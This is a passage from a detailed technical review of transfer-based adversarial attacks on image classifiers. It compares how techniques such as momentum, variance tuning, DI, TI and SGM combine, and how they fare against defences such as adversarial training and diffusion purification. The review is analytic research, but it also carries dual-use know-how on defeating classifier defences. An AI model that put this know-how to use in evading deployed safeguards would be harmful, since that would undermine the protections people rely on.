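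Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect against Google's commercial image classifier. Five attacks had an average success rate of 23.6% on 100 images at the customary settings. Adjusting the settings raised the average by 11.6 points, and adding the paper's new techniques raised it by another 10.8. However, some of the adjustments required more computation. VMI went from ten steps with 20 neighbouring samples to 32 steps with 15, which increased the number of gradients it computes from 210 to 512.

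### A bag of tricks, separately and together

The "tricks" are small changes to existing attacks. One of them, momentum initialisation, runs short attacks from several random starting points, averages their momentum and starts the real attack with that average. It raised MI from 55.6% to 64.4% and VMI from 69.5% to 78.1%.

Scheduled step sizes make the early steps larger than the later ones. The best schedule differed between attacks. An exponential schedule raised MI by 4.3 points but lowered PI, another momentum attack, by 8.1. A logarithmic schedule raised VMI from 69.5% to 73.9%, but VMI reached almost the same result with constant steps and better settings. When both the scheduled and constant-step versions were tuned, the schedule's advantage was 0.3 points.

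The dual example is a second perturbed image that starts from random noise and moves slowly at first. The attack computes gradients at the dual example and applies them to the actual adversarial image, so more of the gradients come from points near the clean image. Averaging several dual examples helped much more than using one. With constant steps, one dual example raised MI from 55.6% to 56.1%, and several raised it to 65.5%. The I-FGSM and MI results form a complete 2×2 design.

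| | Without dual examples | With several dual examples |
|---|---|---|
| Without momentum | 36.1% | 62.3% |
| With momentum | 55.6% | 65.5% |

Combining momentum with dual examples gives a cumulative gain, beating the better of the two techniques by 3.2 points. But the combined gain is 29.4 points, while the separate gains sum to 45.7. The combination also falls short of the 73.8% predicted by multiplying survival rates. Both techniques give early gradients more influence, which could explain the overlap. Momentum keeps these gradients in its running sum, and the dual-example technique computes more of them.

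The remaining tricks change the input or how the attack uses several source models. SSA, an existing attack, alters the image's frequency content. Restricting SSA to the highest frequencies gained 1.8 points, and adding scaling, dropout and noise in that range brought the total gain to 5.4 points. With ResNet-18 as the source, the restriction gained only 0.6 points.

In attacks that use several source models, gradient alignment removes the part of one model's gradient that opposes the average of the others. It added 1.3 to 1.9 points, depending on how the attack merged the models. Asynchronous transformation, which alters the image differently for each model, added 0.7 to 4.2 points. Model shuffle, which attacks the models one after another in random order, added 2.6 points.

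Zhang and colleagues started with the full set of tricks and removed them one after another. The table reverses their order to show what each trick adds to those above it. The rates are averages over five targets with defenses.

| Trick added | Average success rate | Increment in points |
|---|---|---|
| None of the seven | 69.4% | |
| Asynchronous transformation | 69.7% | 0.3 |
| Model shuffle | 70.2% | 0.5 |
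| Gradient alignment | 71.1% | 0.8 |
| Momentum initialisation | 74.3% | 3.2 |
| Scheduled step size | 75.7% | 1.4 |
| Dual examples | 79.9% | 4.2 |
| High-frequency transformation | 80.5% | 0.7 |

Every addition helps, but the tricks were added in only one of 5,040 possible orders, and another order would divide the same 11.1-point gain differently. The high-frequency transformation adds only 0.7 points when added to the six other tricks, but in a separate test of pairs built on MI, it raised asynchronous transformation from 48.5% to 57.0%.

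The 11.1 points are only about half of the gain in the paper's main results, where VMI scores the same 80.5% with all the tricks and 58.9% without them. The attack with all seven tricks removed should also score 58.9%, but it scores 10.5 points higher. Some other difference between the two runs must account for the rest of the gain, and the paper doesn't identify it.

The test of pairs covered six tricks, counting dual examples and the step schedule as one. Each of the 15 pairs outperformed the better of its two tricks alone, by 0.3 to 6.8 points, with an average of 2.3. These gains are cumulative, but they don't establish that the tricks are "orthogonal", which is what Zhang and colleagues conclude.

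They don't give the success rate of the plain attack, with no tricks, but the pairs still allow an indirect test of additivity. If gains add in percentage points, S(A) + S(B) − S(AB) equals the plain attack's rate, so it should be the same for every pair. The values range from 41.7% for the high-frequency and asynchronous transformations to 47.6% for two pairs that include gradient alignment. No single baseline makes all 15 pairs additive, although sampling error probably accounts for some of the spread.

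### Learning which transformations to combine

An attacker can also choose a new combination for each image or each step. Yuan, Zhang and Shan trained a network called AITL to do this in *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (2021). During training, AITL receives an image and a random sequence of four transformations from a pool of 20, and learns to predict how many of 11 models the resulting attack will fool. To attack a new image, AITL starts from a random sequence, adjusts its internal representation of that sequence to raise the predicted success, and converts the result back into four transformations.

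Yuan and colleagues compared AITL with random sequences from the same pool and with a fixed stack of Admix, DI, scaling and cropping. All the attacks used momentum and five repetitions per step. The fixed stack averaged 81.5% from Inception v3 to six unsecured targets, compared with 86.0% for random sequences and 92.8% for AITL. The fixed stack beat each of its four components on all six targets, and the best component, scaling, averaged 73.9%.

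A copying error probably explains why an ensemble experiment in the same paper appears to contradict this, with the fixed stack losing to DI alone on two targets. The stack's rates on both targets are identical to Admix's and don't fit the average improvement given in the text.

AITL needs 11 extra models for training. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced L2T, which needs only the source model. L2T keeps a probability for each of 100 operations. At each step, it samples ten sequences of two operations, averages the gradients and updates the image. It then raises the probabilities of the operations that gave the source model a higher loss.

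Zhu and colleagues motivate L2T with an experiment on the order of operations across steps. Shuffling the image was the best of five operations for a one-step attack on a picture of a dog, but in a two-step attack, cropping and then scaling fooled the most targets, six out of nine. The best three-step sequence they found was shuffling, rotating and shuffling again. These results come from a few individual images, and one of the 125 possible three-step sequences would score highest even if order made no real difference.

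They also removed each kind of operation from L2T's pool in turn. Every removal lowered success. Removing scaling lowered it by 23.5%, while removing translation or blending in other images lowered it by 3.1% each. AITL also selected scaling most often, and it selected geometric changes more often than colour changes. Yun and colleagues found colour changes especially useful, but they were adding them to DST, which already resizes, shifts and scales the image. A transformation that is weak alone may be the best one to add to a combination that has nothing similar.

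### Variety or more gradients?

As with LI-Boost, part of the gain from adding an augmentation in parallel could come from averaging more gradients. At each step, DST uses 5 copies of the image, DST with greyscale uses 10, and the six-part combination uses 30.

Yun and colleagues also built a larger combination of 33 augmentations that uses 165 copies, and found that a random 30 of those copies gave roughly the same success rate. They then combined DST with Gaussian noise, again using 165 copies. This made the gradients more consistent from step to step than any other attack they measured, yet it transferred slightly less well than the six-part combination with 30 copies. This suggests that varied augmentations help in a way that more noisy copies don't, and that gradient consistency alone can't explain how well an attack transfers.

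AITL compared random sequences of transformations with a fixed stack, using the same number of repetitions for both. The random sequences' success rate was 4.5 points higher on undefended targets but no higher on 11 defended targets (44.8%, versus 45.1% for the fixed stack). The random sequences also drew on 16 transformations that the fixed stack lacked, so the gain on undefended targets may come from better transformations as well as more variety.

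The number of gradients also matters. When Zhu and colleagues raised the number of sequences that L2T averages over from one to 20, success rose from 75.7% to 91.1%, but raising it to 50 added only 1.5 points. Lengthening each sequence from one operation to two raised success from 80.9% to 89.0%, and lengthening it to five added another 2.3 points.

The benefits of variety and averaging also depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging over extra copies hardly helped DI, which changes the image only slightly, but greatly helped Admix, SSA and scaling, which change it more. Stronger changes make each gradient noisier, so they need more averaging before their variety improves transfer.

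The evidence on choosing transformations well is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues report that random choice averaged 54.1% over nine models, while L2T averaged 89.6%. That gap is surprisingly wide, because L2T's probabilities start out random and have only ten steps to change. They don't say in the main text how many sequences the random version averaged. If it used only one per step, much of the gap would come from the difference in the number of gradients.

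Newer attacks still vary the number of gradients and the range of operations together. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) includes a version of OPS, an attack that samples several noisy copies of the image and applies several random operations to each. With ten copies and ten operations per copy, it would compute 101 gradients per step, including one at the unaltered image. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) likewise averages over a chosen number of randomly transformed views. A fair test of either attack would hold the number of gradients fixed while changing the range of operations.

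### What a search can select for

Testing many combinations and reporting the highest score tends to overstate how good the top combination is, because random error usually raised its score. If 128 combinations were equally good and each measured rate had an independent error of half a point, the highest-scoring one would appear about 1.3 points better than it is.

Yun and colleagues guided their search with the same kind of target-model scores that they later reported, used largely the same models for both, and did not describe a separate set of images for the search. Zhang and colleagues also chose the best settings and schedules by how well they worked on the target models. Yuan and colleagues avoided this overlap by training AITL on one set of 1,000 images and one group of models, then testing it on different images and models.

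The 33-part combination led by more than luck of this size can explain. It averaged 92.6% on unsecured targets, compared with 85.0% for the best older attack. Against an ensemble defence on the small images of CIFAR-10, a setting the search didn't use, it scored 80.0% and the best older attack 52.6%. Against Google's classifier, however, it led by only 0.8 points, and the six-part combination scored 4.8 points below the best older attack.

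The way Yun and colleagues found the 33 augmentations gives even less information about the individual parts. They used a genetic search, which starts with random combinations, favours those that score well, and mixes and alters them to produce the next round. With 20 combinations and two rounds, it tried at most about 60 of the 281 trillion possible subsets of 48 components. They had checked the method on the 128 combinations, where it came within 1% of the best score, but 60 attempts could cover nearly half of that much smaller set.

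Each initial combination included each component with a probability of 55%, so it would contain about 26 of the 48 by chance. Many of the 33 components in the winning combination may have been there from the start and done no harm. The winning combination includes CutMix, which had lowered DST's score by 27.8 points, and leaves out greyscale, which had helped DST most.

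## Re-tests under common settings

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own attacks at settings they chose. In their February 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues compare the attacks in each category under common settings. For untargeted attacks, they normally compute perturbations for 1,000 images on ResNet-50, using the usual ten steps. They then test the perturbed images on seven other undefended networks, three convolutional and four transformers, and on five defences.

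Wang and colleagues leave combinations across categories for others to examine, but some of the methods they compare build on one another, with MI extending I-FGSM and VMI extending MI. The lead author, Xiaosen Wang, also designed VMI and has a stake in how it ranks. The benchmark's code is public, so others can check the results.

The averages in the benchmark's tables include ResNet-50 itself, which all three attacks fool more than 99% of the time. Leaving it out lowers every average and widens the gaps between them.

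| Attack | Average as printed | Without ResNet-50 | Seven unsecured targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% | 19.6% |
| MI | 38.3% | 33.1% | 34.3% |
| VMI | 52.7% | 48.8% | 54.6% |

On the unsecured targets, momentum adds 14.7 points to the success rate and variance tuning adds another 20.3. Momentum helps more on VGG-16 (21.4 points) than on the transformer ViT (7.0), while variance tuning helps more on ViT (17.4) than on VGG-16 (12.9). Variance tuning also multiplies the odds of success by more on ViT (2.8) than on VGG-16 (1.8), so a ceiling effect doesn't fully explain the pattern.

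### Adding one technique to momentum

Momentum is the benchmark's default base, so several other rows also show momentum plus one technique. The table averages their results over the same seven targets.

| Added to momentum | Gradients per image | Average success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 34.3% | |
| TI | 10 | 31.1% | −3.2 |
| SGM | 10 | 47.2% | +12.9 |
| DI | 10 | 50.9% | +16.6 |
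| Variance tuning | 210 | 54.6% | +20.3 |

SGM and DI improve on momentum without computing extra gradients. Variance tuning outperforms DI by 3.7 points but needs 21 times as many gradients.

Adding TI lowers the average success rate. It makes no difference on VGG-16, where the attack scores 57.9% with or without it, but on the transformer Swin it reduces success from 28.1% to 19.0%. An attacker who already uses momentum and wants to fool ordinary networks would do better without the kernel version of TI.

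### Later attacks that score below VMI

The benchmark lists 21 gradient-based attacks after VMI. Ten of them score lower than VMI on the seven unsecured targets, and three of those score lower than MI. Wang and colleagues blame this on unfair comparisons, in which designers leave out strong existing attacks and test against weaker ones. They found the same problem among attacks that transform the input. Several of these attacks average gradients over many transformed images but don't beat DEM, an earlier attack that averages over several random resizings.

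This explanation is plausible, but a method that scores below VMI can still add something. Two such attacks, GNP and IE-FGSM, score 42.7% and 42.1%, roughly 8 points above MI, and need only about two gradients per step, compared with VMI's 21. Someone with limited computation could reasonably prefer either to VMI.

PGN, which came second in the category, uses a two-gradient penalty similar to GNP's but also samples 20 random points around the image. On the seven targets, MI scores 34.3%, GNP 42.7% and PGN 75.7%. Most of PGN's lead over MI therefore seems to come from the sampling, although GNP and PGN may also differ in their other settings.

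### The interaction loss

Wang, Ren and colleagues, who designed the interaction loss (IR), found that it clearly beat momentum in some pairings, by nearly 14 points when transferring from ResNet-34 to Inception-ResNet v2. In the benchmark's re-test, the two are nearly equal.

| Target | MI | IR |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9% | 59.4% |
| MobileNet v2 | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| Inception v3 | 37.4% | 36.2% |
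| ViT | 14.5% | 14.8% |
| PiT | 22.5% | 22.9% |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 27.7% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Average | 34.3% | 34.6% |

With 1,000 images, sampling error could easily produce any of these differences. The averages printed for IR and several other attacks in its category don't match the individual rates in their rows, so this comparison uses the individual rates.

Many things differ between the two experiments:

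- **Base attack.** The designers added IR to a plain attack. The benchmark's default is momentum, so its IR row probably shows what IR adds to momentum, a pair that the designers never reported on its own.
- **Number of steps.** The designers ran 100 steps of 2/255, and the benchmark runs ten of 1.6/255.
- **Choice of step.** The designers used leave-one-out validation, at least for their baselines. The benchmark describes no such selection.
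- **Source model.** The benchmark uses ResNet-50, which was not among the designers' four source models.
- **Settings.** The weight on the penalty and the number of random draws may differ as well.

The number of steps could matter because the penalty starts weak. Under the quadratic approximation from the theory section, its gradient is proportional to the current perturbation, so it contributes nothing to the first step. If a pixel keeps moving in one direction until it reaches the limit, its displacement, averaged over the attack's gradient computations, is 45% of the budget in the ten-step attack. The average is 96% in the 100-step attack, because the pixel reaches the limit after eight steps and stays there. The designers' 100-step version therefore applies the penalty at nearly full strength for far more steps.

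The base attack could also matter, because the IR penalty has less to remove if momentum already reduces interactions. But IR still helped SGM, which also reduces interactions, so this overlap doesn't obviously explain the whole difference. Running IR from ResNet-50 with and without momentum, at both ten and 100 steps, would separate the effect of momentum from that of step count.

### Matching the computation

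In a compute-matched comparison, two attacks use the same number of passes through the source model. If one attack computes 20 gradients at each of T steps, its baseline should also use 20T passes.

IR computes about 65 gradients per step at its designers' setting, or about 650 per image over ten steps. IR scored 20 points lower than VMI on the undefended targets, and if the benchmark kept that setting, it used about three times as many gradients.

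How the baseline uses its passes matters as much as how many it has. It can take more steps or average more gradients at each step. TA-Bench, an older benchmark from *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), tested the second option. It compared IR, variance tuning and a third attack each with a simple control that used the same random changes to the input and the same number of backward passes, but just averaged the gradients.

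All three controls transferred better than the attacks they imitated. The control for variance tuning is essentially variance reduction with uniform noise, so its result is consistent with the two techniques having closely related formulas.

The control for IR randomly drops patches of the perturbation and averages the resulting gradients. There is a reason to expect it to behave like IR. Suppose the attack's ordinary loss is the same score v that defines the interactions. For a random set S of grid cells, subtracting λ times the interaction then gives

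(1 − λ) · v(all) + λ · [ v(all except S) + v(S) ] − λ · v(none)

The last term is the score of the clean image, which the attack can't change. At λ = 1, the value the designers used for ResNets, the first term also disappears. The remaining term is the score of images that carry only part of the perturbation, the same score an attack raises when it drops patches at random. If the ordinary loss is something other than this score, such as cross-entropy, the match is only approximate. Even so, a penalty on cooperation can turn into another way of averaging gradients, as PGN's penalty on steepness did.

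Li and colleagues conclude that input changes and gradient averaging may account for more of these attacks' success than the mechanisms their designers proposed. They cite a 2022 benchmark by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, for the point that averaging over several altered copies can improve any attack that transforms its input.

### More steps for the plain attack

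The other way to use extra passes is to run more steps. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) tested this for their own attack, BMAT, in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*. BMAT uses its extra computation to find a good starting perturbation. It runs a short trial attack that raises the source model's loss while adjusting the model's weights to resist the attack. It then changes the starting perturbation so that the trial's result works better on a second model, and repeats the process. Finally, it runs an ordinary ten-step attack from the resulting starting perturbation.

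They computed the perturbations on ResNet-50. The averages below cover their seven unsecured targets, and PGD is the plain attack.

| Attack | Backward passes | Average success rate | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 9.3% | 2.7 s |
| PGD | 40 | 9.2% | 3.2 s |
| RAP | 40 | 5.8% | 3.1 s |
| RAP | 400 | 11.1% | 6.9 s |
| BMAT | 40 | 17.7% | 4.6 s |

Quadrupling the plain attack's steps did not improve its results. RAP did worse than the plain attack when both had 40 passes, and did better only when RAP had 400.

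BMAT's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Its count of 40 passes covers three ten-step trials and the final ten steps, but not the computation that adjusts the starting point, and it takes nearly 50% longer to run than PGD with 40 passes. In the main experiments, BMAT also uses a second model, Inception v3, while PGD uses only one. When Liu and colleagues replaced Inception v3 with a randomised version of ResNet-50, BMAT still beat ten-step PGD, by 22.5% to 15.5%, but much of that gain came from one target, MobileNet.

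The PGD rate in that last comparison is 15.5%, but the table above gives 9.3% for the same number of steps and the same targets. The paper doesn't explain the difference. In the experiment with the higher rates, PGD reached 16.3% with 40 steps and BMAT reached 21.5%, so BMAT's lead was 5.2 points instead of 8.5. In both experiments, extra plain steps added at most about a point.

This result shows that more steps can't replace BMAT. Averaging might still be able to, because none of these controls uses its 40 passes on noisy or transformed copies of the image. Liu and colleagues didn't test IR either, and the same experiment would be worth running on it, with both extra-step and averaging controls.

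### Pairs that need no extra gradients

To show that BMAT works with many attacks, Liu and colleagues also ran older techniques separately and together. Those baseline runs include SGM with and without several other techniques, under common settings. SI averages gradients over scaled copies of the image.

| Base attack | Base alone | With SGM | SGM's increment in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 15.5% | 25.9% | 10.4 |
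| TI | 16.7% | 28.1% | 11.4 |
| SI | 20.2% | 33.1% | 13.0 |
| MI | 24.2% | 33.8% | 9.6 |
| DI | 31.4% | 44.4% | 13.0 |
| VMI | 32.5% | 42.0% | 9.6 |

Each pair does better on average than either technique alone, so the gains are cumulative. They are also close to additive in percentage points. SGM adds 10.4 points to the plain attack and between 9.6 and 13.0 to the others. Its gain is slightly below 10.4 points with MI and VMI, and above 10.4 with TI, SI and DI.

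SGM, MI, DI and TI all leave the number of gradient computations unchanged, so extra computation can't explain the gains from pairing SGM with any of the other three. This is stronger evidence for combining techniques than most of the larger combinations provide. The success rates are low enough that the 100% ceiling has little effect, which may partly explain why the gains add up so well here but overlapped so much in HybridIR.

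The same paper reports results for MI combined with DI, which average 43.8% on these targets. That is 3.7 points above the 40.1% predicted by adding the separate gains. The difference would fit the idea that momentum averages out some of DI's randomness, but it isn't strong evidence, because the 43.8% comes from a separate table and the paper's tables don't always agree.

### An earlier grid of combinations

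TA-Bench also included a search over combinations of input changes and forms of momentum. Li and colleagues used each of ten networks as the source for attacks on the other nine. They ran the attacks for 100 steps, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, on 5,000 images that all ten networks classified correctly. They reported the targets' accuracy in percent, so the success rate is 100 minus that figure.

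The best combination used uniform noise, dropped patches, DI, TI and a variant of momentum. It averaged 57.6%, compared with 8.4% for I-FGSM. Every attack in the grid used only one altered copy of the image per step, so the gain didn't come from averaging more gradients within a step. The best combination included TI, although TI made momentum less effective in the 2026 benchmark. The two results concern different versions of TI, because Li and colleagues shifted the image itself, which they found more effective than blurring the gradient.

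More input changes generally helped, but adding scaling to the best combination lowered its success rate to 56.9%, and adding Admix, which includes scaling, lowered it to 55.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that the image had become too distorted for the source model, which is probably also why Yun and colleagues' serial combinations failed. The choice of momentum hardly mattered, since the best three combinations used different forms and scored within 0.04 points of one another.

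The best combination then became a new baseline, and other techniques were added to it. The next table compares each added technique's gain over I-FGSM with its gain over the new baseline. NAA, ILA++, FIA and TAP all target the source model's internal features.

| Technique added | Gain over I-FGSM in points | Gain over the stack in points |
|---|---|---|
| NAA | 18.9 | −0.2 |
| ILA++ | 11.7 | 0.9 |
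| FIA | 11.5 | −11.7 |
| TAP | 0.3 | −9.1 |
| SGM, from ResNet-50 only | 15.2 | 3.7 |

A ceiling effect can't explain these losses, because the stack still failed on more than 40% of images and a ceiling can't turn a gain into a loss. When Li and colleagues added NAA to I-FGSM, it gained 19 points, the most of any technique that works on an unmodified source model, but it gave no benefit on top of the stack. Testing NAA only against I-FGSM would have missed this.

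SGM added less to the stack than to I-FGSM alone when the source model was ResNet-50, but more when it was Swin (21.0 points compared with 4.3). How much a technique adds to a combination can therefore depend on the source model as well as on the other techniques.

### Vision-language models

All of these re-tests measure attacks on image classifiers, apart from some experiments by Liu and colleagues on models that label each pixel. Wang and colleagues also review attacks on vision-language models, which take images and text together. These include attacks that pair momentum with data augmentation and attacks that alter the image and text jointly, but their benchmark doesn't measure any of them. Its results are weak evidence about attacks on vision-language models, which may also have to disrupt the link between the image and the text.

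## Tests against secured targets

In the 2026 benchmark, adding TI to momentum lowered the attack success rate on ordinary networks by an average of 3.2 percentage points. When Wang and colleagues tested the same images on a network behind a diffusion purifier, adding TI raised the success rate from 13.3% to 32.3%. The effect of adding a technique can therefore reverse on secured targets, so results on them need separate analysis.

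### How the defences work

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to a network's training data. In the standard form, developers attack the network itself throughout training, so the examples change as the network does. Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues introduced in 2017, also uses perturbations computed on several other networks, so it prepares the network for transfer attacks in particular. Many papers use three networks that Tramèr and colleagues released: two Inception v3 models, trained with ensembles of three and four networks, and one Inception-ResNet v2 model.

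Other defences clean the image before it reaches the classifier. HGD is a denoising network that won a 2017 defence competition. It learns to remove perturbations by making the classifier's internal features on the cleaned image resemble those on the unperturbed original. NRP also learns to clean images, but without class labels.

Diffusion purification is a defence that adds random noise to the incoming image to drown out the perturbation. It then removes the noise in stages with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. Some of the perturbation may survive, and the process may also alter details that the classifier needs.

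Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, no perturbation below a certain Euclidean length can change the result. That guarantee offers little protection in most of these experiments. When colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224×224 image by 16/255 gives a perturbation of length about 24. Guarantees for images of this kind usually cover lengths of a few units at most.

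Tests against the early defences show little about how attacks would fare against stronger ones. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes the defence used to test the interaction theory as adversarial training on single-step attacks. It argues that researchers still develop transfer attacks using weak defences and large perturbation budgets, which makes the attacks look more effective than they are. The early tests also often use source models with the same architecture as the secured targets, such as an ordinary Inception v3 against an adversarially trained one.

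### TI with the interaction loss

Wang, Ren and colleagues tested TI and the interaction loss (IR) on the three networks from Tramèr and colleagues, using two source models and a budget of 16/255. They report results with neither technique, each one alone, and both together. In the table, "ens3" and "ens4" mean training with ensembles of three and four networks.

| Source → secured target | Plain | TI | IR | TI + IR | Gain over better part | Additive prediction |
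|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 → Inception v3 (ens3) | 9.8 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 34.1 | 4.3 | 42.1 |
| ResNet-34 → Inception v3 (ens4) | 10.5 | 21.5 | 23.6 | 33.1 | 9.5 | 34.6 |
| ResNet-34 → Inception-ResNet v2 (ens3) | 5.4 | 16.1 | 14.7 | 23.7 | 7.6 | 25.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → Inception v3 (ens3) | 13.8 | 28.1 | 26.0 | 40.9 | 12.8 | 40.3 |
| DenseNet-121 → Inception v3 (ens4) | 13.1 | 27.5 | 24.1 | 51.0 | 23.5 | 38.5 |
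| DenseNet-121 → Inception-ResNet v2 (ens3) | 7.9 | 21.2 | 15.9 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 29.2 |

The combination outperforms each technique alone in every row, so the gains are cumulative. With ResNet-34 as the source model, the combined gain is 8.0, 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points less than the sum of the separate gains, but with DenseNet-121 it is 0.6, 12.5 and 1.4 points more.

The difference between the two sources is uncertain and depends partly on the scale used. If each rate came from 1,000 images, the standard error of these differences would be about 2.7 points, so only the 8.0-point shortfall and the 12.5-point excess would stand out from sampling error. In log-odds, five of the six pairs fall short of the additive prediction, including two from DenseNet-121. For DenseNet-121 against the first Inception v3, adding log-odds predicts 46.2%, but the measured rate is 40.9%.

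The 51.0% result is the exception on that scale, and it doesn't fit the rest of the table. In the other seven comparisons between the two Inception v3 targets, the ens4 version is at most 0.7 points easier to fool than the ens3 version, and usually harder, but here it is 10.1 points easier. Wang, Ren and colleagues don't comment on the figure. It could be real or a misprint. A value near 40% would match the other rows and make the pair roughly additive, so I wouldn't base any claim of synergy on this result.

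TI needs no extra gradients, so an attacker already running IR can add it with almost no extra computation. Adding it to IR gains 4.3 to 9.5 points when the source model is ResNet-34 and at least 14.7 points when it is DenseNet-121. Adding IR to TI is much less attractive because it multiplies the number of gradients by about 65.

The paper's main table of secured results leaves out HybridIR, even though HybridIR beat each of its components on unsecured targets. The TI results can't show how HybridIR performs against secured targets, because HybridIR doesn't include TI.

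IR's separate gain on secured targets also needs confirmation. In the 2026 benchmark, IR scores within one point of momentum on all five defences. The benchmark's experiment differs from the designers' as much here as it did on unsecured targets, so it doesn't directly contradict their result.

### Variance tuning, transformations and several sources

Wang and He combined more techniques, starting with momentum and adding variance tuning, three input transformations (DI, TI and scaled copies of the image), and finally several source models. For each source, they report results for momentum alone, with variance tuning (VMI), with the transformations, and with both. This is another 2×2 design, with momentum as the baseline and the three transformations treated as one component.

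The table averages their results over the same three secured networks.

| Source | MI | VMI | MI + transformations | VMI + transformations | Additive prediction | Multiplied-survival prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 10.7 | 27.2 | 57.1 | 73.2 | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Inception v4 | 12.9 | 33.4 | 65.6 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 73.7 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 16.4 | 40.5 | 74.7 | 81.1 | 98.9 | 82.0 |
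| ResNet-101 | 19.4 | 38.9 | 70.4 | 77.1 | 89.9 | 77.6 |
| All four together | 33.0 | 60.4 | 89.2 | 92.3 | 116.7 | 93.6 |

The full combination outperforms each of its parts for every source and every secured target. The gains in percentage points add up almost exactly when the source is Inception v3, but the combined gain is well below the sum for the other sources. For those sources, taking the images that momentum missed and multiplying the fractions that survive each added technique predicts the results to within 1.3 points. Variance tuning and the transformations therefore behave much as if they succeeded independently on those images, although agreement between averages can't show that they do.

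The Inception v3 row also shows that the gains depend on the target. On the three unsecured targets, variance tuning adds 26.1 points to momentum alone but only 5.4 when the transformations are also used. On the secured targets, it adds 16.5 points without the transformations and 16.0 with them. Success rates on the secured targets are further below 100%, so they have more room to rise. This explains only part of the difference, because the combination exceeds the survival prediction on secured targets and falls slightly short of it on unsecured ones.

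The gain from each addition depends on the order in which the attacker makes them. Starting from momentum on Inception v3, adding variance tuning, then the transformations, then the other three sources gives gains of 16.5, 46.0 and 19.2 points. Adding the sources first, then the transformations, then variance tuning gives gains of 22.3, 56.3 and 3.1 points. The transformations contribute the most in both orders, but variance tuning contributes much less when it is added last.

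Wang and He tested their combined attack on nine more defences. The best version had an average success rate of 90.1%. It used Nesterov momentum (NI), which computes each gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image.

| Attack, all with transformations | One source | Four sources |
|---|---|---|
| MI | 56.5% | 85.1% |
| MI + variance tuning | 69.6% | 88.9% |
| NI | 52.8% | 83.5% |
| NI + variance tuning | 70.0% | 90.1% |

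Adding variance tuning to momentum raises the attack success rate by 13.1 percentage points with one source model and by 3.8 with four. The share of remaining failures it removes falls only from 30% to 26%, so most of the apparent diminishing return arises because success rates cannot exceed 100%.

According to the paper's abstract, the stack with a 90.1% average success rate improves on the best earlier attack "by 85.1%". The table shows that 85.1% is the earlier attack's average success rate, so the improvement is 5.0 points. The 6.6-point gain mentioned elsewhere in the paper is over NI without variance tuning.

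The nine defences also overlap. Five of them, including three based on image compression, clean the input to the same network, the ens3 Inception v3 from the earlier table. With four sources, the best stack fools that network on 95.5% of images without any cleaning. The figure rises to 97.1% with JPEG compression and 97.4% with a learned compressor called ComDefend. Neither helped the network in this test, so success against them adds little to the result on the network alone.

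The best sampling radius for variance tuning differs between secured and unsecured targets. Wang and He varied the radius of the neighbourhood from which VMI samples its gradients. Success on unsecured targets peaked at 24 levels (1.5 times the budget), while success on adversarially trained targets was still rising at that point, so they chose 24 levels as a compromise. An attacker who tunes a combined attack on ordinary networks will probably use too small a radius for secured ones, and could then underestimate what variance tuning can contribute.

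### Five newer and older defences in one benchmark

Of the five defences in the 2026 benchmark, the adversarially trained network comes from a 2020 paper by Wong, Rice and Kolter on faster adversarial training. The benchmark's rows show what several techniques add to momentum, as they do for the unsecured targets.

| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | Diffusion purification |
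|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| MI + TI | 41.7% | 25.4% | 32.5% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| MI + DI | 41.4% | 42.0% | 28.8% | 58.3% | 19.9% |
| MI + SGM | 41.3% | 25.3% | 28.6% | 64.3% | 15.0% |
| MI + variance tuning | 41.9% | 47.5% | 30.5% | 61.3% | 22.9% |

Adding momentum to I-FGSM, and then variance tuning, raises the success rate at each step against all five defences, but the gains vary widely. Together, the two additions raise success by 41.6 points against HGD, more than the 35.0 points they gain on the unsecured targets. They gain 14.2 points against diffusion purification and only 2.2 against adversarial training.

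The best technique to add to momentum depends on the defense. Variance tuning helps most against HGD, SGM against NRP, and TI against smoothing and diffusion purification. TI beats variance tuning by 9.4 points against diffusion purification, with 1/21 as many gradient computations.

TI's blur may explain this, because it tends to make the perturbation coarser. Random noise and denoising probably remove fine patterns more easily than coarse ones. PI, which also moves part of the perturbation onto neighbouring pixels, scores 38.3% under purification, although it does worse than momentum on the transformer PiT (16.9% versus 22.5%). These results fit the explanation, but varying the size of the blur and measuring how much of the perturbation survives purification would test it more directly.

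The ranking of stronger attacks also changes with the target. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, averages 84.5% on the seven unsecured targets, while PGN averages 75.7%. The order reverses under diffusion purification, where PGN reaches 44.5% and BSR 32.4%. PGN also leads against adversarial training and smoothing, but BSR leads against HGD. Averaging over all five defences would hide these differences, and an attacker who chose components by their average on unsecured targets would often choose the wrong ones for a particular defence.

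OPS, which combines random noise with random transformations, still reaches success rates of 88.9% against purification and 98.1% against HGD under this budget. This suggests that combining varied copies can also work against secured targets. But the benchmark doesn't include OPS with only the noise or only the transformations, so the high rates could come from the combination or mostly from one of its parts.

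### The floor from clean errors

The 39.7% rate for I-FGSM on the adversarially trained target looks high for a plain attack, and it is higher than the same attack's 36.5% on the undefended VGG-16. The attack probably did not cause most of that 39.7%.

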